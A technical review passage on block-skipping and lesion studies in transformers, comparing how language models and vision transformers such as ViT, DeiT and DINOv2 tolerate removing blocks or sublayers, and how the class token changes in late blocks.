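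Late attention may be expendable because each token's vector already contains most of the relevant information from other tokens. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) disturbed the vectors of earlier tokens at different depths and found much smaller effects in the top 30–50% of the blocks. It also replaced the vectors of chosen tokens with those of tokens from a different prompt. The model's answer followed the replacement when it was made in about the first two thirds of the network, but after later replacements the model still answered the original question.

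This result may not carry over to models that must represent a whole input as one vector. He and colleagues (2026) also tested E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B adapted for document search, which takes its vector for a text from the last token. Removing eight attention sublayers lowered its average search score from 58.9 to 53.4, while removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it only to 56.8. On multiple-choice questions, removing attention sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct had not lowered the score, while removing MLP sublayers had lowered it by five points.

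*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that removing attention does less harm to models that average all their token vectors than to those that use only the last token. This is probably because an average still includes every token when attention has moved less information between them. A vision transformer that classifies from its class token resembles the last-token models, since attention must carry information from the rest of the image to that one token.

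Studies that remove whole blocks also suggest that the later part of the network is more redundant. He and colleagues found the lowest scores in deep blocks other than the last ones. *ShortGPT* (2024) removed blocks containing about 25% of a model's parameters and kept up to about 90% of its performance. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half the blocks with little loss on question answering, but they briefly fine-tuned the model afterwards, so their result does not show how well an unmodified network tolerates the removal. Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026), in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, a study of vision models, summarise the usual finding for language models as redundancy in the middle-to-late layers.

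There is a geometric reason why the importance score tends to favour removing late blocks. For a small update, the score is approximately

S ≈ ‖Δ⊥‖² / (2‖X‖²),

where Δ⊥ is the part of the update at right angles to X. If the stream grows longer as updates accumulate, an update of the same size gets a lower score in a late block than in an early one. The small losses after removal show that the score still finds parts the model can do without, but they do not show that it finds the best ones.

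Later blocks aren't always redundant either. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which trained models with up to 1,024 blocks, reports that the first few blocks are crucial and that importance then increases with depth. Its proposed design normalises the stream itself after every update, which keeps the stream from growing as it usually does and may partly explain the difference.

### How the objective changes the choice

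Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, tested whether a model has a fixed set of redundant blocks. They used seven search methods to choose seven or nine blocks to remove from each of three models with about 8 billion parameters. When the methods were set to minimise perplexity on web text, the removed blocks formed mostly unbroken runs in the middle-to-late part of the model. When the methods were set to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to common-sense questions, the removed blocks were more scattered.

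The simplest method scored each block individually and dropped those whose removal did the least harm. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B with seven blocks removed. Perplexity (lower is better) is an average over three text collections, and accuracy is an average over six multiple-choice tasks.

| Blocks chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 10.3 | 75.9% |
| Perplexity on web text | 21.0 | 59.3% |
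| Common-sense questions | 166.3 | 62.5% |

The model with eight times the perplexity answered more questions correctly. When nine blocks were removed from Qwen3-8B, the two choices of which blocks to remove gave perplexities of 32 and 54,071, but similar accuracies of 54.7% and 53.3%.

Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the text together, so their results do not separate the two effects. They also used one random seed per setting. Even so, gaps this large make it unsafe to call a block redundant without naming the task and the score.

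### Why the scores do not translate into image accuracy

Perplexity responds to any change in the probability of the correct token, but top-1 accuracy, the usual score for image classifiers, changes only when the model's top answer changes. Suppose damage cuts the probability of every correct answer from 0.9 to 0.45 and spreads the remaining probability thinly over many alternatives. Perplexity doubles, but accuracy stays at 100% because the correct answers are still the most likely. Suppose instead that there are only two possible answers and the damage cuts the probability of the correct one from 0.51 to 0.49 every time. Perplexity rises by 4%, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

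Agreement compares the damaged model's outputs with those of the intact model, whereas accuracy compares them with the correct answers. If an image classifier is right 85% of the time and its damaged copy agrees with it on 90% of images, the copy's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Disagreements also accumulate when a language model writes. If each token had an independent 95% chance of matching, the chance of reproducing a 100-token answer exactly would be about 0.6%. A different wording can still be correct, but this accumulation helps explain why accuracy falls more on written answers than on multiple-choice ones.

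Multiple-choice accuracy is the closest of these measures to an ImageNet score, since the model picks from fixed options without writing an answer. However, guessing gives a much higher score on these tasks than on ImageNet. Of the eight tasks in the LLM-Drop comparison, four offer two options and four usually offer four, so guessing would average about 37.5%, compared with 0.1% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Llama-2-13B without eight blocks kept 89% of its raw score, but only 76% of its margin over guessing. A pruned language model that keeps 90% of its raw score may therefore have lost more of its margin over guessing than an image classifier that keeps 90%.

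### BERT, a closer relative of the vision transformer

BERT differs from ViT in fewer of these ways, because its attention runs in both directions and it has a class token, an idea that ViT borrowed. Sun and colleagues scored BERT-Large on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising a paraphrase, where the model gives one answer per input. Skipping, reversing or shuffling the middle blocks again lowered scores gradually. Repeating the centre block again did worst, and three parallel passes did best.

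The usual GLUE procedure fine-tunes the whole network, so BERT could adapt to its new arrangement. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the tests as retrained-head tests, freezing the blocks and training only a new output layer. In both versions, the three parallel passes sometimes scored higher than the intact model. These tests, like those on Llama2, left the outer blocks in place unless the altered run of blocks was very long. Their block-by-block results are for Llama2-7B, so the evidence for BERT is much more about its middle blocks, which tolerate changes, than about those at its ends.

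## Removing blocks from the first vision transformers

In 2021, Andreas Veit and five colleagues at Google repeated the 2016 skipping tests on vision transformers. The tests are a small part of their paper (Bhojanapalli et al.), which mostly compares how altered images affect vision transformers and residual networks. The researchers had noticed that the vectors in the residual stream seemed to change very little from one late block to the next, so they wondered whether the network needed all of those blocks.

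The researchers used the original models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. In the names ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, the letters B and L stand for Base and Large, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. One version of each model was pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and another on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million. Every version was then trained further (fine-tuned) on ImageNet, mostly with images of 384 by 384 pixels, which give 576 patch tokens and one class token. The researchers skipped parts of the trained networks and measured accuracy on ImageNet without retraining. An appendix extends the tests to models with 32-pixel patches and to versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images that contains ImageNet.

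The intact 16-pixel models had these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Pretrained on | ViT-B/16 (12 blocks) | ViT-L/16 (24 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M | 84.1% | 87.1% |

### One block at a time

The researchers skipped each block in turn, then only its attention sublayer, then only its MLP sublayer. They report that, apart from the first block, they could remove any single block or sublayer without substantially reducing accuracy. The larger models and the models pretrained only on ImageNet lost the least accuracy.

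"Substantially" is vague, and the results appear only as curves on an axis from 45% to 90%, where a loss of one or two points would be hard to see. Viespoli and Nanni later removed one block from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and accuracy fell by 7 points, even though they chose the block that changed the direction of the residual stream's vectors the least. That loss is small compared with a drop to chance accuracy, but large for practical use.

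The first block probably matters so much because it is where patches first exchange information and where the first nonlinear step occurs. Without it, the second block receives a kind of vector that it never received in training. Lad and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the first block of a language model, which they treat as an extension of the embedding. The explanation also fits the convolutional networks without projections between stages, in which skipping the first block was catastrophic.

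A different test from the same year suggests that the first block's computation matters more than whether its input is complete. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) removed some of the numbers entering a block instead of the whole block. ViT-L held up well with up to 25% of them missing. Removing numbers in the early layers reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a residual convolutional network, much more than that of the vision transformers, although the designs are too different for a close comparison, according to the paper.

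Removing the last block did not have an unusually large effect. This is a little surprising, because the class token changes quickly in the late blocks, and the classifier reads it immediately after the last one. One reason may be that the classifier uses only one of the 577 vectors that the last block updates. Several late blocks may also help update the class token, so that removing any one of them rarely changes which class gets the highest score. These models were therefore fragile to single-block removal only near the start, similar to the language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, where only the first block was crucial. That paper describes its test as, to its authors' knowledge, the first repeat of the 2016 deletion experiment on transformers, but the Google study came two years earlier.

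### Many blocks at random

Bhojanapalli and colleagues next removed several blocks at once. For each number of blocks n, they removed 25 random sets of n blocks, always keeping the first block. They plotted the average accuracy, its standard error, and the best and worst results. Accuracy fell gradually as n rose, but quickly in the smaller models.

Keeping the first block was a sensible way to measure how much the network depends on the others. If the researchers had drawn from all the blocks, a quarter of the three-block sets from ViT-B would have included the first one, and the average would have mixed two very different cases. But keeping it makes the networks look more robust than they would if the researchers had removed blocks entirely at random, and the curves don't show the effect of removing the first block, the most fragile part of the network.

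The curves mainly show how much removal a whole network can tolerate, not how the importance of the remaining blocks varies with depth. A random set of four blocks from the 11 that ViT-B could lose includes the last block 36% of the time, and the average combines these sets with all the others. A wide gap between the best and worst draws would show that the choice of blocks matters, but not which blocks matter most. In their tests on language models, Sun and colleagues always removed a run of blocks from the middle, so their results are more informative about position.

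Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, repeated this test with ten random selections of blocks for each number removed. Their models were trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet. Removing a third of the blocks reduced ViT-B's accuracy to close to zero, but ViT-L's only fell from 85% to about 75%.

They do not mention protecting the first block, which complicates the comparison. If they did not protect it, about a third of the draws at that point would have lacked it. That alone cannot explain ViT-B's near-zero average, because the draws that kept the first block must also have failed. For ViT-L, if losing the first block ruined the model and a third of the draws lost it, the average could not have been above about 57%. The actual average was higher, so either the draws spared the first block, which would happen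 by chance only about 2% of the time, or ViT-L tolerates losing it better than the 2021 summary suggests.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that vision transformers could be "heavily pruned during inference". That is reasonable for ViT-L but too optimistic for ViT-B unless the pruned model gets some retraining, since removing four random blocks from the 2024 version left it with almost no accuracy.

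### Why larger models tolerate more

ViT-L has twice as many blocks as ViT-B, so removing four blocks takes away a third of ViT-B but only a sixth of ViT-L. This must explain some of the advantage of larger models in the 2021 curves, which count the number of blocks removed. But the advantage was still very large when Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of blocks removed. *TOAST* (2024), which replaces a block with a learned linear map instead of skipping it, also found that Base models generally lose less than Small ones, even though both have the same number of blocks.

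Counting paths, as Veit and colleagues did in 2016, gives the wrong prediction here. Removing 4 of 12 blocks leaves 1 in 16 of the original paths, and removing 8 of 24 leaves 1 in 256, yet the larger model keeps far more of its accuracy. Counting only short paths doesn't help much. About 25% of the three-block paths survive in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one, which is too small a difference to explain why accuracy is near zero in the smaller model and 75% in the larger one.

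A more natural explanation is that each block in a deeper network makes a smaller update. If a deeper network spreads similar work over more blocks, each block contributes less to the final sum, and later blocks receive a less unusual input when one is missing. ViT-L also uses longer vectors than ViT-B, so comparing them does not separate the effect of depth from that of width. Chen and colleagues also found that RepLKNet, a convolutional network with about as many blocks as ViT-L but fewer parameters, kept more accuracy than ViT-L at every share of blocks removed, which suggests that the number of parameters is not the deciding factor.

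### Why models pretrained on more data tolerate less

The models pretrained on large datasets were less robust to losing blocks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tentatively suggest that these models make fuller use of their layers, and the accuracies of the intact models offer some support for this. With ImageNet pretraining, ViT-L was 1.4 points worse than ViT-B. The larger model gained nothing from its 12 extra blocks, so it is not surprising that it could lose some of them with little loss of accuracy. ViT-L was 3 points better than ViT-B with JFT pretraining, so its extra capacity evidently helped there.

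However, the two sets of models differed in more than their data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues list these pretraining settings:

| | ImageNet models | JFT ViT-B/16 | JFT ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 300 | 7 | 14 |
| Images processed in total | 0.4 billion | 2.1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Dropout | 10% | none | none |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

They trained ViT-L/16 on JFT for both 7 and 14 passes, and the accuracy in the lesion study matches the 14-pass version.

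Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. This trains the network to work with missing information, although it does not remove whole blocks as stochastic depth does. Dropout could therefore make the ImageNet models more tolerant of a skipped block, regardless of which images they were trained on. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which could make each block's update smaller and skipping it less harmful. The strength of that pull also depends on the learning rate, which differed between the models. The JFT models also processed between 5 and 11 times as many images. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result, and the study did not vary them separately.

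The comparison also depends on whether one measures tolerance by the accuracy a model loses or by the accuracy it has left. If damage brought both ViT-L/16 models down to 70%, they would be equally accurate, but the JFT model would have lost 17 points and the ImageNet model less than 7, because the JFT model started higher.

Vision transformers do not seem to need special training for a basic tolerance to losing blocks, just as the 2016 residual networks did not. The published training settings do not include stochastic depth for any of the models, and they list no dropout for pretraining on JFT. The JFT models still tolerated the removal of any single block except the first.

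### Whole blocks, attention and MLPs

Removing n whole blocks hurt performance more than removing n sublayers of either kind. Bhojanapalli and colleagues infer from this that there is little co-adaptation within a block, meaning that its attention and MLP sublayers do not depend heavily on each other.

The algebra for skipping one of two neighbouring blocks also applies to the attention and MLP within a single block. Skipping only the attention removes its update and the change that update causes in the MLP's output. If the MLP depended heavily on the attention update, running it alone could add something misleading to the residual stream, and removing both might be safer than removing just the attention. In the 2021 models, removing both was worse, so running the MLPs alone at least did no net harm.

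This is fairly weak evidence of independence, though, because removing n blocks takes away 2n sublayers, which should do more damage anyway. A stricter test would compare the damage from removing both sublayers with the sum of the damage from removing each. In the algebra, the two separate losses add up to the joint loss plus the MLP's reaction, so they would equal the joint loss if there were no reaction. Even that test would be rough, because accuracy does not add up the way vectors do. The pattern also does not hold for every model. Viespoli and Nanni found that DINOv2, a later and deeper model, lost less from removing ten whole blocks than from removing ten sublayers of one kind.

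Removing attention sublayers also hurt more than removing the same number of MLP sublayers, even though MLP sublayers are larger. In ViT-B, the MLP's two 768 by 3,072 weight matrices have twice as many weights as the attention sublayer's four 768 by 768 matrices.

A likelier reason is that the class token receives information from the patches only through attention. With all the attention sublayers removed, the class token would be the same for every image, and the model would be right 0.1% of the time. Some information about the image would still reach the classifier if all the MLPs were removed instead. The tests removed only random subsets of sublayers, but this dependence on attention probably explains part of the difference. It would also fit the results for E5-Mistral, the search model that reads a single token and lost more from missing attention than from missing MLPs.

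Bhojanapalli and colleagues say that language transformers may behave in the opposite way. They cite *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) and similar results from their own experiments, for which they give no figures. The cited paper supports only half of the contrast. Michel and colleagues found that many individual attention heads were unnecessary. In a translation model, removing one head at a time from the encoder made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and four of those removals improved the translations. In BERT, they could remove about 40% of the heads with no noticeable loss. Reducing any one BERT layer from 12 heads to its best single head lowered accuracy by less than one point.

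But they never removed an MLP, so their results cannot show which sublayer matters more. They also left at least one head in every layer they cut down, so information could still move between tokens there. Even so, some layers needed more than one head. When the last attention layer connecting the translation model's encoder and decoder was reduced to a single head, BLEU, a standard translation score, fell by 13.6 points from 36. The later experiments on Llama-2 and Mistral, which removed whole sublayers of both kinds, are much better evidence for the contrast. Later work on vision transformers has made the contrast less clear, because which sublayer is more expendable varies from one model to another.

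### Compared with the 2016 residual networks

Bhojanapalli and colleagues describe their results from removing single blocks as in line with those for residual networks. The two kinds of network have similar overall tolerance to losing a block, but their fragile blocks are in different places.

| | Residual network (2016) | ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 54 | 12 and 24 |
| Main test images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
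| Before the first block | A convolution | A linear map of each patch |
| Most sensitive blocks | The two that change resolution | The first |
| Many blocks removed | Error rises smoothly | Accuracy falls gradually, faster in ViT-B |
| Blocks exchanged | Error rises smoothly | Not tested |

A vision transformer of this kind never changes resolution, so it has no equivalent of the two sensitive blocks inside the residual network. In Greff and colleagues' terms, the whole transformer is like one long stage that begins with a rough estimate. On that view the two results agree, because in both networks the block that starts a new set of features is the important one.

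The *Tuned Lens* paper says that the first layer was also exceptionally important in the residual networks that Veit and colleagues tested in 2016. But for the CIFAR-10 network, they reported a noticeable change only when they removed blocks that change resolution. They also left the initial convolution in place, so the first block received features that already combined neighbouring pixels. ViT's patch map combines pixels only within each patch, so different patches aren't connected until the first block runs.

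The number of blocks also affects the comparison. One block is 2% of the 54-block residual network from 2016 and 8% of ViT-B. Removing 8% of the residual network means removing four or five blocks, which would have raised its error by about 6 points if the damage built up evenly. ViT-B lost a similar 7 points from one block in the later test. The match is partly luck because the datasets differ, but the residual network may look more tolerant of single skips mainly because each of its blocks is a smaller share of the network.

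When more blocks are removed, the models' ranking depends on their depth. The residual network's error rose from 6% to 20% with 19% of its blocks removed, and its performance dropped severely at 37%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a harder task, ViT-L's error rose from 15% to only about 25% with 33% of its blocks removed, while ViT-B failed almost completely with the same share removed. Chen and colleagues left ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks, out of their chart because it was much more fragile than ViT-B. So neither family is consistently more robust, and residual connections alone are not enough for a network to withstand losing a third of its blocks.

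## What the class token does in the last blocks

The late blocks of the original vision transformers barely change most token vectors. But the class token, the only one the classifier uses, changes fastest in those blocks. A late block can therefore look redundant in a measure that weights all tokens equally and still affect the classification.

### Correlations between blocks

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recorded the vectors after each block for 4,096 ImageNet images and correlated every block's output with every other block's. When they included all the tokens, the late blocks of ViT-L/16 formed one large group with very similar outputs. The class token alone changed slowly in the early blocks and rapidly in the late ones. They concluded that the late blocks make only limited updates to the patches and mainly collect, in the class token, the information needed to classify the image.

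Both results can be right because the first depends almost entirely on the patch tokens. If a block left all 576 patch tokens unchanged but replaced the class token with an unrelated vector of typical size, the correlation over all tokens would still be about 576/577, or 0.998.

The class token changes slowly at first, but some of the high correlation between early blocks may come from its starting vector, which is the same for every image, rather than from settled information about the picture.

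### Blocking attention between patches

The researchers also altered the attention sublayers of trained models, without retraining them, because a correlation cannot show what the network needs. They first let each patch attend only to patches within a certain distance, while the class token could still exchange information with every patch. Accuracy fell gradually as they reduced the distance. In most cases, it fell much further when they blocked the same number of patch pairs at random.

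They then blocked all attention between patches in some of the blocks of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on JFT-300M, leaving only attention between the patches and the class token. Accuracy fell significantly when they did this in the first blocks, but relatively little when they did it in the last ones. The patches evidently need to exchange information in the early blocks and have mostly finished doing so by the last ones.

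The contrast between the first and last blocks is real but probably smaller than it looks. Blocking attention between patches in the last block cannot affect the answer, because the classifier ignores the patches, while a disturbance in the first block passes through all the others. Blocking also shifts much of each patch's attention to the class token, since the attention weights must still sum to one. In the first blocks, that token contains almost nothing about the image, so every patch receives an unusual input made up largely of nearly the same vector.

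The patches' MLPs also kept running, and the class token could still pass information from one patch to another over two blocks. The test therefore shows that late blocks hardly need direct exchange between patches, but not that the patches could stop changing.

### How much each block adds

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured the size of each update directly. For every token and sublayer, they divided the length of the vector on the skip connection by the length of what the sublayer added to it:

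‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖.

A high ratio means the token passes through almost unchanged. At a ratio of 10, the update can turn the vector by at most about 6 degrees, while at a ratio of 2 it can turn it by up to 30. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token had higher ratios than the patches in the first half of the network, and this reversed in the second half. Most of the late change in the class token came from the MLPs, although the MLPs can only transform information that attention has already brought in. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since a small attention update may carry all the new information about the image.

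The ratios were also much higher in the vision transformer than in ResNet-50, so each sublayer makes a smaller relative change. That should make skipping one less harmful, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that removing blocks hurt ResNet-50 much more than ViT-B.

Raghu and colleagues then trained several vision transformers from scratch, each without skip connections in one chosen block. This is the reverse of a lesion, because the chosen block kept f(x) and discarded x. The networks could also adapt to the missing connections during training. Performance dropped by 4% when the chosen block was in the middle.

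The representations before and after the chosen block had very little in common, whereas in an ordinary vision transformer even distant blocks have similar representations. Much of the similarity between blocks must therefore come from the skip connections, which carry the same vectors forward. Two late blocks can have nearly identical outputs because both add little to a long vector, even if they add different things. This is another reason not to treat the correlated late blocks as copies of one another.

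### Reading from the class token or from the patches

The patch tokens might change little in late blocks because further changes would not improve them, or because training does not push them to change. Raghu and colleagues provided evidence for the second explanation by training a ViT-B/32 that classifies from the average of its patch tokens. They used the same settings as for the class-token version, except for a lower initial learning rate. The two models performed about equally well when each used its own readout.

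The two models' patch tokens were very different, however. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to each token separately, using ten training images per class. In the last block of the class-token model, a classifier that saw only one patch token got roughly 6–10% of test images right, depending on the patch's position. In the last block of the averaging model, it got 57–58% right, up from about 39–44% one block earlier. The class-token model's patch tokens also stayed closely tied to their own parts of the image, while the averaging model's had become much more alike.

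*Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022) offers the same explanation, that late patch tokens change little partly because only the class token enters the classifier. A loss on the class token does not depend on the patch vectors that the last block outputs. Training therefore adjusts the last MLP only through its effect on the class token, although the network also applies it to every patch.

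Classifiers fitted to the class token, meanwhile, keep improving in the last blocks. Raghu and colleagues fitted one classifier to the class token and another to the average of all the tokens in the class-token model. The two did equally well until the last several blocks, where the one fitted to the average stopped improving. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a ViT-L/14 from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In the middle layers, a classifier fitted to the class token did worse than one fitted to ordinary patches, but in the final layers it did better.

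The same paper tested whether the CLIP model still uses the patches in its last layers. Some patch tokens have unusually large values and draw attention away from the rest. Replacing them with nearby ordinary tokens in those layers improved search results on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. The correct match came first in 37.5% of searches on COCO, up from 35.3%, and in 67.0% on Flickr30k, up from 65.2%. These small gains show that the patches available to the class token in the last layers still affect the result.

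### Directions and disturbances in DINOv2

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, followed the tokens through DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. They used the Giant version with four register tokens and 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Because the vectors grow longer with depth, the researchers scaled each one to length 1 and measured only its direction. A token's angular speed at block ℓ is the angle between its directions before and after the block:

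s_ℓ = arccos⟨x̂_(ℓ+1), x̂_ℓ⟩,

where x̂ is the scaled vector. The register tokens turned slowly and steadily, the patches turned at an intermediate speed, and the class token turned sharply near the end. The speeds changed abruptly at the boundaries between phases, which are runs of blocks with similar outputs. The registers were also the first to approach their final directions, followed by the patches and then the class token.

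A token that turns slowly can still be important. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) split the vectors of DINOv2's register tokens into separate features. Disrupting the most active features reduced the cosine similarity of the model's representation by 48%, compared with 0.3% for features from patch tokens with unusually large norms. A lesion study based only on how far each token turns would miss the registers' contribution.

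Jacobs and colleagues also added a little random noise at one layer and measured how far the final direction moved. The effect on patches shrank the later they added the noise, while the effect on the class token grew when they added it late.

Two opposing effects may explain the difference. Noise of a fixed size changes the direction of a longer vector less, so late noise should do less harm to any token whose vector has grown. But fewer blocks remain to correct late noise, and the researchers found that disturbed vectors tended to bend back towards their original paths. The first effect seems to be stronger for patches, and the second for the class token. The result therefore shows that the class token has little time to recover from a late disturbance, but not necessarily that late blocks contribute more to the class token. Skipping a block also differs from adding random noise, because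 it removes a particular update from every token at once.

### Adding the class token late

If the class token is needed only in the last blocks, a network could leave it out until then. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, tried this with DeiT-Small, a 12-block vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. They argued that the usual design uses the same weights for two conflicting purposes: guiding attention between patches and summarising the patches for the classifier.

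They first added the class token partway through an otherwise ordinary network. They then built CaiT, which has two stages. The first stage has ordinary blocks and no class token. In the second, the patches are frozen and only the class token changes. Only the class token has a query, while the keys and values come from both the class token and the patches:

query = W_q · x_class, keys = W_k · [x_class, x_patches], values = W_v · [x_class, x_patches].

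With one query instead of one per token, the computation needed for attention grows linearly with the number of patches rather than quadratically.

| DeiT-Small variant | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token from the start | 79.9% |
| No class token, patches averaged | 80.3% |
| Class token added after block 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0% |
| Class token added after block 10 | 80.5% |
| Class token added after block 11 | 80.3% |
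| 9 ordinary blocks, then 3 for the class token only | 79.6% |
| 10 ordinary blocks, then 2 for the class token only | 80.3% |
| 11 ordinary blocks, then 1 for the class token only | 80.6% |
| 12 ordinary blocks, then 2 for the class token only | 80.8% |

The differences are too small to show that adding the class token late is much better, but they show that it isn't necessary in the first ten blocks. If the network is trained that way, one block is enough to collect the information used for classification. Freezing the patches for the last two blocks also doesn't lower the score compared with the standard design. The restricted-attention test could not show this, because it let the patches keep changing. Freezing them for the last three blocks gave the lowest score in the table, so the patches may still gain something from the tenth block.

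These designs also show that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to its depth profile. In the version with 11 ordinary blocks and one for the class token, skipping the last block would leave the class token identical for every image and reduce accuracy to 0.1%. But rapid change in the late blocks doesn't by itself make any single one essential. In the ordinary ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, skipping the last block did no unusual harm, probably because several late blocks update the class token.

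Later work suggests that sharing weights with the class token harms the patches mainly in the early blocks. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, gave the class token and the patches separate weights in parts of a ViT-L trained with DINOv2's method. The two still interacted in the attention sublayers. The researchers then used the patches for segmentation (labelling each part of an image) and scored the results by the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100.

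Using separate weights in the first half of the network raised the score from 64.5 to 65.7, but using them in the second half did not change it. Classification accuracy stayed between 85.0% and 85.4% throughout. So the class token's presence in the early blocks can affect the quality of the patch representations, even though the token takes in most of its information later.

### How language models differ

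In a GPT-style model, each position starts with its own token and must end as a prediction of the next one. The late blocks must make that change at every position, and each position provides a training signal. In a vision transformer trained through its class token, only the class token has to produce a prediction, and it starts with no image content to replace.

Skipping a late layer in a language model removes part of the final conversion from every vector that the readout uses. In a class-token model, the skip changes hundreds of patch vectors as well as the class token, but only the class token is used in the readout. In the language models tested in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tokens had mostly finished drawing on earlier tokens about two thirds of the way through the layers, while the class token takes in much of its information after that point. Late attention may therefore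 be less expendable in class-token vision transformers than in language models.

DINOv2 trains the class token and the patches with separate losses. The patch loss can push its late blocks to keep improving the patch representations, so results from the original vision transformers may not carry over to DINOv2.

### A prediction about the depth profile

If this account is right, the depth profile should depend on where the answer comes from. Skipping a block removes its update to the class token and its updates to the patches. When the classifier reads the class token, the missing patch updates can matter only through later attention:

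damage from skipping block ℓ ≈ effect of the missing class-token update + effect of the missing patch updates through blocks ℓ+1 to L,

where L is the last block. For the last block, the second effect is zero. When the readout uses the patches, the two kinds of token change places in the formula.

Suppose each block of a trained class-token model is skipped in turn, and each resulting model is scored with both the class-token and patch readouts. Skipping an early block should lower both scores, because all later computation depends on the patches. Skipping a late block should lower the class-token score more than the patch score. If the training loss was applied only to the class token, skipping the last block might not lower the patch score at all.

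A network trained to average its patches, however, could be just as sensitive near the end as a class-token model. Its late blocks change the patches considerably, as the jump from about 39–44% to 57–58% in the last block shows. Comparing two separately trained networks could therefore miss an effect that would appear in one network with two readouts.

Skipping a late block could also affect an average of the patches more than the small change in each patch would suggest. Jacobs and colleagues found that the patches in DINOv2-Giant increasingly move in the same direction in late blocks. An average keeps the movement that patches share and cancels much of the rest. With 256 patches, unrelated updates of equal size shrink to about a sixteenth of that size. Segmentation would be a cleaner test because it uses the patches separately.

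A literature search found no study that skips blocks one at a time and compares the depth profiles from the two readouts. The closest results come from researchers who altered or removed late blocks for practical reasons.

*Pay Attention to Your Neighbours* (2024) adapts CLIP to segmentation without retraining it. The method removes the MLP and the skip connection from the last block, on the grounds that the MLP's weights suit whole-image tasks rather than local ones. This fits the prediction, but the method also changes the attention in that block to favour nearby patches, so any improvement can't be attributed to the removal alone.

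*Monocular Robot Navigation with Self-Supervised Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a more direct comparison. The researchers cut a 12-block model short at different depths and trained a new classifier on its patch tokens to segment images for a robot. Results levelled off or got worse beyond five blocks. This fits the idea that a classifier reading patch tokens needs little from the late blocks, but the task was narrow and may not need deeper features. Cutting off the last blocks and retraining the head also disrupts the model less than skipping a block and keeping the old head, because no later block receives unfamiliar input.

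A third result shows that reading from patches does not make a task robust in general. Jacobs and colleagues trained a copy of DINOv2-Base that reuses three blocks to reproduce the original's 12. With new linear heads, the copy kept 98% of the original's ImageNet accuracy (83.0% against 84.5%) but only 91% of its segmentation score (43.0 against 47.5). The classification head used the class token together with the average of the patches, while the segmentation head used the patches alone. The copy differs from the original at every depth, so the result does not isolate the effect of the late blocks. But segmentation may be more fragile overall, so a fair test would have to compare how the damage to each task varies with depth, rather than the total damage.

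## Replacing one block at a time in ViT, DeiT and DINOv2

The 2021 study published its block-by-block results only as curves on a coarse scale. *TOAST*, which presents a method for reducing the computation vision transformers need, reports numbers for individual blocks. In its 2026 version, Irene Cannistraci and six colleagues altered one block at a time in the Small (S) and Base (B) sizes of ViT, DeiT and DINOv2, all with 12 blocks. They mostly replaced the block with a matrix instead of skipping it, which is a less severe test.

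### A matrix in place of a block

The researchers run 500 training images through the intact network and record the vectors that enter and leave a block. If the entering vectors are the rows of X and the leaving vectors are the rows of Y, they look for the matrix T that minimises the squared error

‖Y − XT‖².

This is ordinary least squares, with the solution T = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY whenever the inverse exists, so finding T requires no training. The block is then removed, every token's vector is multiplied by T, and accuracy is measured.

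Skipping a block discards its whole update f(x), while replacing it with a matrix keeps the part of the update that a linear function of x can reproduce. The matrix acts on each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens as attention does. The damage from this replacement therefore measures what the block does beyond applying one fixed linear change to every token.

The researchers number the blocks from 0 to 11, and their matrices predict each block's output from the previous block's output, so they cover only blocks 1 to 11. They could have fitted a matrix from the patch embeddings to the output of block 0, but they left that block in place throughout. "Layer 1" in their results is therefore the second block, and their profiles provide no evidence about the first, the only block that was clearly indispensable in the 2021 tests.

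### How much gentler the matrix is

The researchers also tried a true skip for some blocks. The table shows how many points ImageNet accuracy fell with each change once they had trained a new linear classifier for five epochs.

| Model (intact accuracy) | Block | Skipped | Replaced by a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (73.9%) | 1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| DeiT-S | 3 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
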